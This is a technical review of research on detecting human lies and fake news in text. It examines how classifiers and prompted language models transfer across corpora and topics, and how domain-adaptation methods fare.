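*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reviews the psychological theories that predict linguistic signs of lying. Inventing a story takes mental effort, so lies should be shorter and simpler than truths. Liars may want to distance themselves from what they say, and so use "I" less and "he" or "they" more. Real memories contain sights, sounds, places and times that invented stories lack. Liars may also avoid names and other details that somebody could check. Researchers usually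 look for these signs with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in psychological categories such as emotion or thinking.

### Transfer between five corpora

Panda and Levitan (2023), in *Deception Detection Within and Across Domains*, tested whether a classifier trained on one kind of deception recognises another. They used five English corpora:

- **Hotel reviews:** 800 truthful and 800 fake reviews, an enlarged version of the dataset by Ott and colleagues.
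- **Imitation news:** 490 articles from mainstream American news sites and 490 fakes that online workers wrote in the same style.
- **Single sentences:** 7,168 statements from workers who each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies on any subject.
- **Essays:** 400 short texts by Americans about abortion, the death penalty or a best friend.
- **LIAR:** the PolitiFact statements, with "half-true" and all lower ratings counted as deceptive.

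LIAR does not really belong with the other datasets, because its labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the speaker meant to deceive. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on word counts.

| Trained on | Tested on news | Sentences | Essays | Hotel reviews | LIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation news | 0.633 | 0.490 | 0.525 | 0.516 | 0.547 |
| Single sentences | 0.485 | 0.605 | 0.375 | 0.550 | 0.551 |
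| Essays | 0.561 | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.487 | 0.615 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.515 | 0.503 | 0.450 | 0.887 | 0.360 |
| LIAR | 0.510 | 0.498 | 0.487 | 0.516 | 0.653 |

The hotel classifier scored 0.887 on hotel reviews and between 0.360 and 0.515 on everything else. No other classifier scored above 0.550 on hotel reviews.

The LIAR column is misleading because 1,657 of the 2,559 test statements count as deceptive, so always answering "deceptive" scores 0.65. The classifier trained on LIAR scores 0.653, so it learned almost nothing. The essay classifier's 0.615 is worse than that constant answer, although it looks like the best transfer in the table. The hotel classifier's 0.360 is about what it would get by calling every statement truthful.

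The essay test set has only 80 texts, so random guessing would often score five or six points away from 0.50. The essay classifier's 0.562 on its own corpus is within that range. Only the classifiers for hotel reviews, imitation news and single sentences clearly beat chance on their own corpora, and all three lost nearly all of that advantage on the other balanced corpora.

Fine-tuning BERT raised in-domain scores to between 0.61 and 0.91, but its accuracy averaged 0.51 over the twenty cross-domain pairs. Adding labelled texts from the new domain helped, as it did for Dell'Oglio and colleagues.

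### Five measures of distance

Panda and Levitan then tested whether the distance between two corpora predicts how badly a classifier transfers between them. They correlated each of five distance measures with the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT across the twenty pairs. If distance causes poor transfer, the correlations should be strongly negative.

| What the measure compares | Correlation with transfer accuracy |
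|---|---|
| Vocabulary: the share of all words that the two corpora do not have in common | −0.25 |
| Word frequencies: how differently the two corpora use their 1,000 commonest words | −0.36 |
| Word weights: the average gap between the weights that two logistic regressions, one per corpus, give each word | −0.27 |
| Sentence representations: the angle between the two corpora's average sentences, as BERT or DistilBERT encodes them | −0.09 to −0.52 |
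| Word relations: how the similarities among common words differ, after training word representations on each corpus | +0.10 |

The fourth measure has four versions because the researchers used two networks, each with and without fine-tuning on deception data. Of the eight correlations, only the −0.52 for DistilBERT without fine-tuning was statistically significant. Panda and Levitan did not correct for testing eight correlations, and this one would not be significant after a standard correction. They also write that all the correlations are negative, although the last one is positive.

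Like the divergence D in the Ben-David bound, most of these measures need no labels, so they stay the same even if a word that marks lies in one corpus marks truths in the other. The comparison of word weights uses labels from both corpora, so it should come closer to λ, but it predicted transfer no better than the others.

Panda and Levitan also used the distances to recommend a training corpus for each test corpus. They report an average accuracy of 0.550, against 0.511 for a random choice. Those scores match their transfer results only if the method chose a test corpus for each training corpus, which is the reverse of what a user needs. Choosing the best training corpus for every test corpus would have given an average of only about 0.565, so there was little to gain from choosing well.

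### Crowdsourced fakes and paid fakes

The truthful reviews in the hotel corpus came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so the classifier could have scored well there by telling the two groups of writers apart, without detecting lies. Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues (2020) were able to test this in *Fake opinion detection* because they had a set of reviews from the real trade in fakes.

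In 2011 and 2012, journalists reported on authors who had bought glowing reviews and on a professional reviewer who wrote them. Fornaciari and colleagues collected 776 Amazon reviews that were either written by that reviewer or posted for books by four authors who had admitted buying reviews. For comparison, they took 776 five-star reviews of books by writers too famous to need to buy reviews, such as Arthur Conan Doyle and Stephen King. They then paid online workers to write 1,552 fake reviews of the same books. They asked the workers to imagine working for a company that sells reviews, and to write at least 750 characters in about five minutes.

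The researchers trained a classifier on 150 features of wording and grammar. In each experiment below, they used the real reviews of famous writers' books as the truthful training texts and tested the classifier on the 1,552 Amazon reviews.

| Fake reviews in the training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bought reviews from Amazon | 89.6% |
| Workers' reviews of the books that had bought reviews | 75.8% |
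| Workers' reviews of the famous writers' books | 50.8% |

The last two rows differ only in which books the workers wrote about, yet the score is 25 points lower in the third row than in the second. In the second row, the fake reviews concern one set of books and the truthful reviews another, in both training and testing, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the books. In the third row, recognising the books no longer helps, and the classifier flagged 37% of the bought reviews and 36% of the genuine ones. Fornaciari and colleagues conclude that similarity of domain affected performance much more than untruthfulness did.

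Their best result has the same weakness. The bought and genuine reviews also concern different books, so some of the 89.6% must reflect topic. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers counted every five-star review of the four authors' books as fake, including any by sincere admirers.

In a final experiment, they trained a classifier to separate the bought reviews from the workers' reviews of the same books. Both groups are fake, so a classifier that detected only deception could not have told them apart, but this one was right 85.9% of the time. Professional reviewers and online workers evidently write differently, and a dataset that combines truthful reviews from customers with fake ones from workers probably contains a similar difference.

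### Signs of lying in fourteen corpora

*UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) puts fourteen English corpora, with 164,085 texts in total, into a common format. The lies come from reviews, opinion essays, interviews, court testimony, and games in which players have to deceive each other. Some labels come from the writers themselves, and others are based on the rules of the game or a court's verdict.

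No sign of lying was consistent across the corpora. References to other people were associated with lying in a good number of them, as the distancing theory predicts. But "I" was also associated with lying in eight of the fourteen, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Words about thinking, which liars are expected to use less, were clearly more common in truthful texts in only two corpora.

The correlation between "I" and truthfulness differed especially widely between two kinds of review. It was −0.33 in the hotel reviews, where liars used the word more, and +0.39 in one collection of Amazon book reviews, where they used it less. Someone inventing a hotel stay probably has to keep writing "I" to seem to have been there, while a person praising an unread book can avoid it.

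They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on each corpus and tested it on all fourteen. It usually did best on the corpus it was trained on, and transferred better between similar corpora. For example, RoBERTa trained on the hotel reviews scored an F1 of 0.76 for the deceptive class on the Boulder corpus, another set of elicited reviews. When trained on Boulder and tested on the hotel reviews, it scored 0.66.

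Neither score is good evidence of transfer. Half the hotel reviews are fake, so labeling all of them fake gives a score of 0.67. The Boulder baseline is unclear, because the paper lists 451 deceptive reviews in its table but 451 truthful ones in its text. If the text is right, labeling every review deceptive gives 0.82.

The collection has at least one other labelling problem. It lists 1,552 truthful reviews from Fornaciari and colleagues, who had only 776. The other 776 appear to be the workers' fakes, since the workers wrote only fake reviews.

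### Arguments that the writer does not believe

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger designed the DeFaBel corpora to remove differences of this kind. They label a text as deceptive if its author doesn't believe the position it argues for. For example, a text correctly arguing that camels' humps store fat is labeled deceptive if its author thinks they store water.

The first corpus uses thirty statements on which people's beliefs vary, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. German speakers wrote arguments for statements they were given, then reported what they believed. This produced 643 deceptive texts and 388 truthful ones.

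The order of the steps was a weakness, because people who argue for a view may come to believe it. In the second corpus, also German, participants first picked the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten, confirmed their choice and gave reasons. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers said the arguments would appear on a public forum and convincing ones would earn a bonus, though everyone received it. The third corpus repeated this procedure in English with participants in the United Kingdom. The second corpus has 968 texts and the third 804, half of them deceptive.

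In the second and third corpora, each person wrote both a truthful and a deceptive text on the same subject, under nearly the same instructions. This design removes the difference between groups of writers that confounds the review datasets.

#### No significant signs

Velutharambath and colleagues computed more than fifty measures for each text, including length, readability, emotion, pronouns and references to time and place. No measure had a statistically significant correlation with the label in any of the three corpora, and no correlation was larger than 0.09 in either direction.

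They ran the same analysis on four older English corpora. DecOp contains opinions on topics such as euthanasia and gay marriage, and Intention contains true and invented plans for the coming week. The third consists of the single sentences that Panda and Levitan used, and the fourth is a larger version of their essay collection. The table gives some of the correlations. A positive number means that the feature is more common in truthful texts, and an asterisk marks statistical significance after correction for the number of measures.

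| Feature | DeFaBel, English | Essays | DecOp | Intention | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | −0.09 | 0.22* | 0.25* | 0.11* | −0.02 |
| LIWC's "authentic" score | −0.05 | 0.28* | 0.22* | −0.04 | −0.04* |
| References to oneself | −0.03 | 0.17* | 0.15* | 0.09* | −0.04 |
| Words about thinking | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07* | 0.14* | −0.09* |
| Proper names | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.15* | 0.05 | 0.04* |

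Words about thinking are associated with truth in DecOp and Intention but with lying in the single sentences. Proper names are associated with lying in DecOp but with truth in the single sentences. The essays and DecOp, which researchers collected in much the same way, show the same associations for most features.

The correlation needed for significance differs between these columns because the corpora differ in size. With 7,168 single sentences, a correlation of 0.04 is significant, but with the 804 texts in the English DeFaBel corpus, it would have to reach about 0.12. DeFaBel may therefore contain undetected signs as weak as those in the single sentences, but signs as strong as those in DecOp would have been significant.

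#### Trained and prompted models

The researchers also trained classifiers on each corpus and tested them on held-out texts about other topics. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for English and a similar model, GottBERT, for German. They gave Mistral 7B, a small language model, only an instruction, which explained that the author's intention mattered more than factual accuracy.

| Corpus | Always the more common label | Logistic regression on verbal signs | Fine-tuned network | Mistral, prompted |
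|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFaBel, first German | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| DeFaBel, second German | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| DeFaBel, English | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Essays | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| DecOp | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Intention | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Single sentences | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

On the first German corpus, the fine-tuned network classified every text as deceptive. The best accuracy on DeFaBel was 0.55 on a balanced test set of 192 texts, which is within the range expected by chance. So even when a classifier is trained and tested on the same kind of text, with reliable labels, there may be no signal of deception for it to learn.

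The prompted models classified most texts as non-deceptive. On the English DeFaBel test set, GPT-4o-mini detected 9% of the deceptive texts and Llama 3.1 detected 5%. Adding examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the balance of the errors, and the reasoning led smaller models to label many more texts deceptive. The best F1 scores on DeFaBel were only 0.53 to 0.57, apart from a prompt under which the model labeled every text deceptive. Larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, were not substantially better.

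Mistral's explanations suggest that it often judged whether an argument was accurate, not whether its author believed it. It labeled the argument that camels' humps contain fat as honest because the information was accurate, although the author believed the opposite. It also labeled as honest an argument that the humps hold water. All these language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's models would do.

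### Whether there is anything to detect

These results may mean that signs of lying exist but differ from one situation to another. The best evidence is that the essays and DecOp share several signs, and that classifiers trained on DecOp did well on topics they had not seen. The lies in both corpora are arguments against the writer's own opinion on a moral question, so the corpora may have captured the signs of that kind of insincerity. If so, λ is small for two corpora of the same kind and large for, say, opinion essays and hotel reviews. A classifier could then work if its users trained it on the right kind of lie.

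The other reading is that text alone does not carry signs of lying, and that earlier successes came from how researchers collected their data. Velutharambath and colleagues lean towards this reading. It explains the review results well, since Fornaciari and colleagues showed that a classifier can separate two sets of fake reviews by who wrote them. It could also explain the DecOp results. Participants did not have to be persuasive, so they may have put less effort into defending a view they rejected. That would explain why the insincere texts are shorter, even if lying caused no strain.

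DeFaBel is strong evidence against universal signs of deception, because such signs should have appeared there. It is weaker evidence that no kind of lie leaves traces. Its participants were openly doing a persuasion exercise, and Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that liars and debaters may write in the same way. The theory about missing sensory detail also concerns memories of events, which hardly anyone would have for a topic like the inside of a camel's hump. Intention, where people invented plans, is closer to what some theories describe, and a fine-tuned network reached 0.70 on it.

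Neither reading offers a rule for detecting lies in an unknown kind of text, but they have different consequences for someone with a narrow task. If the signs of deception are specific to a situation, it is worth collecting lies from that situation, but if they come from collection methods, a high score on the new data may be another artefact. Researchers could help to decide between the two readings by building corpora of reviews or personal stories like the second and third DeFaBel sets, in which each person writes both deceptive and non-deceptive text under matching instructions.

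These findings also weaken the idea that edited newswire is the main cause of poor transfer. Most of these corpora consist of informal writing by ordinary people, and classifiers trained on them transfer about as badly as those trained on news.

Nearly all of the evidence concerns low-stakes lies. Psychologists report clearer signs when liars face serious consequences in person, but researchers have few such texts. UNIDECOR, for example, contains 121 statements of court testimony. A fake-news publisher may have money or an election at stake, but has time to edit and faces no interrogator. Many people who post false stories believe them, so even a perfect lie detector would classify their posts as honest.

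## Experiments in adapting classifiers to a new topic

The signs of fakery differ between collections, so one response is to adapt a classifier to the texts it will be used on. Domain adaptation does this with data from a known new domain, while domain generalisation aims for a classifier that works on domains absent from its training data. Some methods require labelled examples from the new topic, others require only unlabelled texts, and a few require no data from it. The methods with the lightest data requirements have generally helped least.

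### Labelled examples from the new topic

The simplest remedy is to label some texts on the new topic and add them to the training data. Panda and Levitan measured how much this helps, using their five corpora of lies and false statements. They fine-tuned BERT on one whole corpus plus none, a third, two thirds or all of the training texts from a second corpus, then tested it on held-out texts from that second corpus. The table gives accuracy on the hotel reviews, whose full training set has 1,280 texts.

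| Other corpus in the training data | No hotel reviews | 33% | 67% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 0.478 | 0.650 | 0.781 | 0.894 |
| Imitation news | 0.572 | 0.825 | 0.772 | 0.869 |
| Essays | 0.456 | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.853 |
| LIAR | 0.506 | 0.816 | 0.834 | 0.866 |

With three of the four corpora, about 420 labelled reviews raised BERT's score from near chance to above 0.8. The score rose more slowly with the fourth, which consists of single sentences. Scores sometimes fell as the number of labels grew, so differences of a few points mean little.

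The other corpus contributed little to these results. BERT reached 0.909 after training on the hotel reviews alone, better than any score in the table. Across twenty pairs of corpora, adding a second corpus to the full target training set beat the target set alone only four times, and never by more than five points. Ben-David and colleagues had calculated that enough labelled target data makes source data useless, and for hotel reviews 1,280 texts seem to have been enough. Panda and Levitan did not train BERT on a third of the hotel reviews alone, so their results don't show whether a second corpus helps when labels are scarce, which is when people would most want to use one.

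Labeled examples from the target dataset also cannot help much if that dataset is hard to learn. BERT trained on the whole LIAR training set and one other corpus scored between 0.62 and 0.67 on LIAR, where always answering "deceptive" scores 0.65.

Panda and Levitan also pooled all five training sets and fine-tuned BERT on the mixture. Accuracy fell on every corpus, from 0.909 to 0.722 on the hotel reviews and from 0.786 to 0.679 on the imitation news. They suggest that signs of deception in one corpus contradict those in another. The proportions of the mixture may also matter, because LIAR and the single sentences made up 87% of the pooled texts and the hotel reviews 7%. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues pooled equal numbers of texts from their ten datasets, DeBERTa's median score was almost as high as when they trained it on each dataset separately. But proportions cannot fully explain the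 drop, since BERT scored 0.866 on the hotel reviews when LIAR alone outnumbered them eight to one.

### Unlabelled texts from the new topic

Unlabelled texts on a new topic are easy to collect, but labelling them takes time and money. In *Towards universal methods for fake news detection* (2023), Pszona, Janicka and colleagues tested several methods that use only unlabelled texts from the new topic. Their five datasets were ISOT, LIAR, a Kaggle collection of about 20,000 articles, 182 articles from FakeNewsNet, and AMT, a set of 480 short news items. Online workers had written half of the AMT items as fake versions of the real ones. The researchers trained on each dataset and tested on the other four, giving twenty training and test pairs.

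Without adaptation, average accuracy over these pairs was 0.60 for a linear classifier on word counts. It was 0.55 for boosted decision trees on 271 linguistic measures, such as parts of speech and readability, and 0.55 or 0.56 for classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network uses to represent a text. The table gives the average change in percentage points after adaptation. A dash means the paper gives no average for that combination.

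| Method | What it does with the unlabelled texts | Linguistic measures | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance re-weighting | Gives more weight to training texts that resemble the new ones | 0 | – |
| Subspace alignment | Finds the main directions in which each dataset varies and maps one set onto the other | +3 | −1 |
| Geodesic flow kernel | Compares texts along a continuous path between the two sets of directions | +2 | +1 |
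| CORAL | Trains a network so that its features vary together in the same way in both datasets | – | 0 |
| Adversarial dropout | Trains a network so that random versions of its label predictor agree on the new texts | – | 0 |
| VADA | Trains a network to hide which dataset a text came from, and to keep clusters of similar texts on one side of the decision boundary | – | 0 |

The three-point gain from subspace alignment came from a single training set, AMT. Classifiers trained on AMT gained 17 points on average, while those trained on the other four datasets gained nothing on average. Before alignment, the AMT classifier was too inaccurate to use, scoring worse than guessing on both the Kaggle articles (0.42) and ISOT (0.38). Alignment raised those scores to 0.79 and 0.67, but it lowered the average score of the classifier trained on ISOT by four points.

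Re-weighting suits covariate shift, so if that were the main problem, giving more weight to the most relevant training texts should have helped at least somewhat, but it failed. It would also fail, however, if the training set contained hardly any texts like the new ones, and a collection of long articles has few that resemble LIAR's single sentences.

### Training against a domain classifier

Several of the neural methods build on domain-adversarial training, which researchers developed mostly for images. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each text into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses the list to decide whether the text is fake, and a domain classifier uses the same list to guess which dataset the text came from. One step of training goes as follows:

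1. The program takes a batch of labelled training texts and a batch of unlabelled texts on the new topic, and runs all of them through the feature extractor.
2. The label predictor classifies the labelled texts. Its average error is the label loss, L_label.
3. The domain classifier guesses the origin of every text in both batches. Its average error is the domain loss, L_domain.
4. The program adjusts the domain classifier to lower L_domain, and adjusts the label predictor to lower L_label.
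5. It adjusts the feature extractor to lower the combined loss

L = L_label − α L_domain,

where α is a positive number that sets how much the domain loss counts.

Because of the minus sign, the feature extractor lowers its loss by making the domain classifier fail. If training works, the features still separate fake from real among the labelled texts but no longer show which domain a text came from. In terms of the Ben-David bound, this lowers the divergence D, but the loss does not measure the joint error λ.

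The method can erase useful signal when fakes are more common in some topics than in others. Suppose that 80% of articles about miracle cures are fake, that 20% of articles about interest rates are, and that the two topics are treated as domains with equal numbers of articles. A feature that identified every fake perfectly would also let the domain classifier guess the topic correctly 80% of the time, so training would penalise the best possible feature. A very large α would remove every difference between the topics and cause the errors that come from aligning domains with unequal shares of fakes. A small α preserves more of the signal but also more of the difference between topics. Choosing a good value requires labelled texts from the new topic, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

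Pszona and colleagues applied the adaptation method VADA to a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. Average accuracy over the twenty pairs of training and test datasets fell from 0.56 to 0.55. VADA raised the accuracy of a network trained on the Kaggle articles from 0.54 to 0.64 on FakeNewsNet. The largest drop, from 0.70 to 0.57, came when the network was trained on ISOT and tested on the Kaggle articles. These are the two most similar of the five datasets, and the classifier had already transferred fairly well between them.

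Unequal shares of fakes cannot explain that damage, since both datasets are about half fake. The adaptation may have matched fake articles in one dataset with real ones in the other, as in Zhao and colleagues' toy example, where aligning two sets of points made their labels contradict each other. Pszona and colleagues also ranked the methods by how often each was among the three best for a pair, and for both neural networks the version without adaptation ranked first. They think that choosing the length of training separately for each pair would improve the results for sentence embeddings, but that choice, too, would need labelled texts from the new topic.

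### Features and training mixtures chosen in advance

Other remedies use no texts from the new topic. Pszona and colleagues tried to find features that indicate fakes in many datasets. For each pair of training and test sets, they took the three remaining datasets and ranked the features in each by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label. They then trained the classifier using only the features that ranked in the top 100 in all three.

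Average accuracy rose by four points for the linguistic measures, from 0.55 to 0.59, and by one point for word counts. These were the best average gains in the paper, but the improved linguistic classifier still did slightly worse than word counts without feature selection. Much of the gain again came from training on AMT, which improved accuracy by 11 points, compared with an average of less than two for the other four training sets. Pszona and colleagues chose the cut-off of 100 because it gave the best results on the same test pairs, so someone who had to choose it beforehand would probably see a smaller gain.

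Another weakness of selecting features by mutual information is that it ignores direction, so a feature can score well in two datasets even if it indicates fake articles in one and real articles in the other. Fake articles in the Kaggle collection contain more adjectives than real ones, for example, while fake articles in ISOT contain fewer. Numerals, by contrast, are rarer in fake texts in all five datasets. A method that kept only features with a consistent direction might do better, but Pszona and colleagues did not test one.

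They also trained on four datasets at once and tested on the fifth. With word counts, the mixture of all texts averaged 0.62, compared with 0.60 for a single training dataset. (The 0.60 comes from the paper's table of cross-dataset results, because the columns that compare mixtures with single datasets group the single-dataset scores by training set instead of test set.) A balanced mixture of only 728 texts, 182 from each dataset, averaged 0.65. For the other kinds of feature, balancing made almost no difference. Mixing did not help with the corpora that Panda and Levitan used. BERT trained on four of those corpora averaged 0.512 on the fifth, the same as when it was trained on one corpus picked at random. A mixture of essays, sentences and political statements contains nothing much like a hotel review, whereas a mixture of news datasets contains something like the test set.

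Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, looked beyond an article's wording for features that would generalise better. They reasoned that many fake-news sites exist to earn money from visitors, so they counted a page's advertisements, external links, and links for sharing on Facebook and X. They combined these "social-monetisation" features with measures of style. They trained on articles from the 2020–21 edition of NELA, labelled by publisher, and tested on articles shared on Facebook that a fact-checking organisation had labelled by hand. The test therefore measured whether a classifier trained on easily obtained labels also works on articles labelled more carefully.

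They report that measures of style generalised better than word counts, BERT and the language model LLaMA, and that the social-monetisation features raised accuracy further. Their 2022 study had also favoured style, but that result may have come from swapped labels in one dataset, which the new test does not depend on. Its results partly conflict with those of Pszona and colleagues, whose linguistic measures transferred worse than word counts, but agree with those of Przybyła, whose style classifier did better than word counts on new sites. Both of the studies that favour style used training articles with publisher labels, which a classifier can easily memorise from word counts.

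The monetisation features require the original web page, so they cannot be used on a social-media post or copied text. Honest local newspapers also carry many advertisements, and a fake-news publisher with other income can leave advertisements out. The Facebook data are not public, so the result is hard for others to check.

### Mixtures of experts

A single classifier has to apply one rule to every text. A mixture of experts contains several small networks, the experts, and a further network called a gate, which decides how much each expert counts for a given text. If expert i produces the features r_i and the gate gives it the weight w_i, the system classifies the text from the sum

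w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_k r_k,

where the weights add up to 1.

The systems differ in what the gate uses to set the weights. MDFEND, a fake-news system from 2021, learns a list of numbers for each domain, such as politics or health, and its gate combines this list with a representation of the text. The user therefore has to specify each text's domain, and a domain absent from training has no list. MERMAID's gate uses only the content of the text, so it can route texts from an unknown domain to suitable experts.

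Dell'Oglio and colleagues included MERMAID in their leave-one-dataset-out test. It had the best score of the trained methods on six of the ten datasets, counting a tie on FakeVsSatire and a one-point lead on Fakes. It led more clearly on the other four of those six, scoring 0.81 to DeBERTa's 0.67 on PolitiFact, 0.83 to 0.74 on Horne, 0.69 to 0.65 on Celebrity, and 0.66 to 0.47 on NDF, the texts about the Notre-Dame fire.

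MERMAID scored 0.47 or 0.48 on Cidii, Infodemic and LIAR-PLUS. If these figures are accuracies, as DeBERTa's seem to be, always choosing the more common label would have scored higher. All three datasets consist at least partly of social-media posts or short statements. MERMAID did best on news articles, which most of its training datasets also contain. Routing by content probably helps when one of the experts has learned from similar text, but a new kind of text may have no suitable expert.

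MERMAID also did badly with little training data. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained it on 200 texts from each of the ten datasets, its median score was 0.67, compared with 0.85 for DeBERTa, and on Cidii it scored 0.25. They attribute this to routing collapse, in which the gate sends almost every text to the same expert. They report that the gate gave almost all of each text's weight to one expert and that the experts' overall shares were very unequal, as measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the shares divided by their mean).

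The coefficient was above 2 on nine of the ten datasets. This is weak evidence of collapse, because a perfect gate would also send all the Celebrity articles to one expert. A test set with 40 texts from each dataset gives better evidence, because a working gate should spread the weight across experts. The coefficient on that set was 2.42. If there were ten experts and each batch mixed the datasets, one expert received about four fifths of the weight.

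More data improved MERMAID on only some test sets. Dell'Oglio and colleagues repeated the experiment on six datasets with 200, 300 and 400 texts from each. MERMAID's score rose from 0.47 to 0.68 on Celebrity and from 0.52 to 0.82 on Cidii, but it fell from 0.64 to 0.54 on a test set that mixed the datasets. DeBERTa scored higher than MERMAID on Celebrity and Cidii at every size, so it is unclear how much data MERMAID would need to become the better choice for a topic that already has some labels.

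### Rejecting unfamiliar texts

A classifier can also leave texts unlabelled when they are too unlike its training data. To identify such texts, KMeans-Proxy, which Suprem and colleagues proposed in 2022 after testing fake-news classifiers on nine datasets, groups similar training texts and records the centre of each group. The classifier's prediction for a new text is less trustworthy if the text is far from every centre.

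Suprem and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on new texts that overlapped with the training data, and reported that their method improved F1 on unfamiliar datasets by 0.1 to 0.2. How useful this gain is depends on how many texts the filter accepts. If it accepted one post in ten, a moderator would have a better prediction for that post and none for the other nine. On a truly new topic, it might accept hardly any.

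The filter can detect a change in the texts, but an article's closeness to the training data also doesn't show whether the definition of "fake" has changed. A satirical article, for example, may be very similar to a training article that was labelled by a different rule.

### When nobody knows the topic in advance

Plank objects that adaptation assumes a known target domain. This applies to every method here that uses texts from the new topic, labelled or not, and to MDFEND, which needs to know a text's domain. Feature selection, mixed training data, MERMAID and the rejection of unfamiliar texts do not need to know the target domain, but the evidence for them is modest. Feature selection and mixed training data gained at most about five points on average, and MERMAID's larger gains were limited to certain datasets.

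The objection is weaker if a topic becomes known soon after it appears. Nobody could have trained a classifier on the Notre-Dame fire before April 2019, but within hours a platform would have had thousands of posts about it. Adaptation might still be useful if it needs few labels. The 2026 results of Dell'Oglio and colleagues give an idea of how few. Three of their datasets each cover a single event or crisis.

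| Dataset and classifier | No texts about the event | 200 labelled texts about the event | Trained only on the event's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notre-Dame fire, DeBERTa | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Notre-Dame fire, MERMAID | 0.66 | 0.71 | – |
| COVID-19, DeBERTa | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| COVID-19, MERMAID | 0.48 | 0.84 | – |
| War in Syria, DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| War in Syria, MERMAID | 0.54 | 0.48 | – |

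The classifiers in the first column were trained on all the texts in the other nine datasets, and those in the second were trained on only 200 texts from each of the ten. For the fire and the pandemic, as for Cidii, DeBERTa gained far more from the 200 labelled texts on the topic than from all the texts in the other datasets. Doubling the labelled COVID-19 texts to 400 raised its score by only three points in the later experiment. Labels did not help with the Syrian reports, which no method classified well.

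These figures probably overstate how well adaptation would work for an emerging event. Dell'Oglio and colleagues picked the 200 texts at random from the whole dataset, so the classifier could learn from posts that appeared late in the event and then label earlier ones. Many posts about one fire may also repeat the same few rumours, so a classifier could recognise rumours it has already seen without being able to judge new ones. A fairer test would train on the first days of an event and test on the days after. In practice, fact-checkers would also have to judge 200 texts while the event was still news.

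Adapting a classifier also requires deciding which texts belong to the new topic. In these experiments, the dataset a text comes from determines its topic, but a platform receives all its topics in one stream, and the boundaries between domains are fuzzy, as Plank points out. Part of the work can be automated. Pszona and colleagues describe a 2021 system by Silva and colleagues in which an unsupervised method selects the texts for people to label, so no one has to name the topic first.

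Checking claims against evidence would avoid dependence on the topic's style, but only if the evidence exists. Pszona and colleagues tested an automatic fact-checker, built for a competition, that looks for relevant sentences in Wikipedia. It found enough evidence for a verdict on 16 of 2,000 LIAR statements and 283 of 2,000 ISOT articles, and 45% of its verdicts on those articles were correct. Breaking news would be harder still, since Wikipedia would contain little about it.

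## Tests of prompted language models

If narrow training datasets cause the failures, a language model that was not trained on a fake-news dataset should avoid them. Researchers have tested this on many of the same datasets, and the results range from excellent to no better than guessing.

### Ten datasets without training

Alongside their trained classifiers, Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested three language models: Zephyr-7B (2023), Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (2024) and Qwen3-32B (2025). They tried three versions of the instruction and used labelled validation texts to choose among them. The table compares Qwen3's zero-shot scores with those of DeBERTa after training on the other nine datasets.

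| Test dataset | Qwen3-32B, no examples | DeBERTa, trained on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Cidii | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| NDF | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Infodemic | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Celebrity | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| PolitiFact | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| ISOT | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Horne | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Fakes | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| FakeVsSatire | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Qwen3 did far better than DeBERTa on the datasets about Islamic issues (Cidii) and the Notre-Dame fire (NDF), where DeBERTa had labelled almost everything fake. The much smaller Llama 3 scored 0.90 and 0.79 on these datasets, so the advantage does not depend on a very large model.

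DeBERTa did best on three datasets, all with unusual labels. ISOT labels articles by publisher, while Horne and FakeVsSatire count satire as real. A general instruction to a language model doesn't include these rules. DeBERTa could learn the satire rule because when either satire dataset was the test set, the other was in its training data.

Qwen3 scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on the last three datasets in the table. If these figures are accuracies, as DeBERTa's seem to be, always choosing the more common label would do about as well.

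Dell'Oglio and colleagues stress how stable Qwen3 was, with a median of 0.77 in the in-domain, cross-dataset and leave-one-dataset-out tests. This stability mostly results from the test design, because a zero-shot model does not change between the tests and the test texts overlap heavily. Qwen3's scores across datasets, which range from 0.52 to 0.92, better indicate how it would perform on a new topic.

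### Examples in the prompt

Adding solved examples to the prompt helped when they came from the dataset under test. Llama 3's score rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on ISOT, and Qwen3's rose from 0.86 to 0.92 on NDF, above the 0.87 that DeBERTa reached after training on NDF.

Adding examples from other datasets to the prompt often did not help. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, they lowered Llama 3's score on ISOT from 0.74 to 0.63 and Qwen3's on Cidii from 0.92 to 0.85, though Qwen3's median barely changed. Domain shift can therefore affect prompted models through their examples, but it does much less harm this way than through training.

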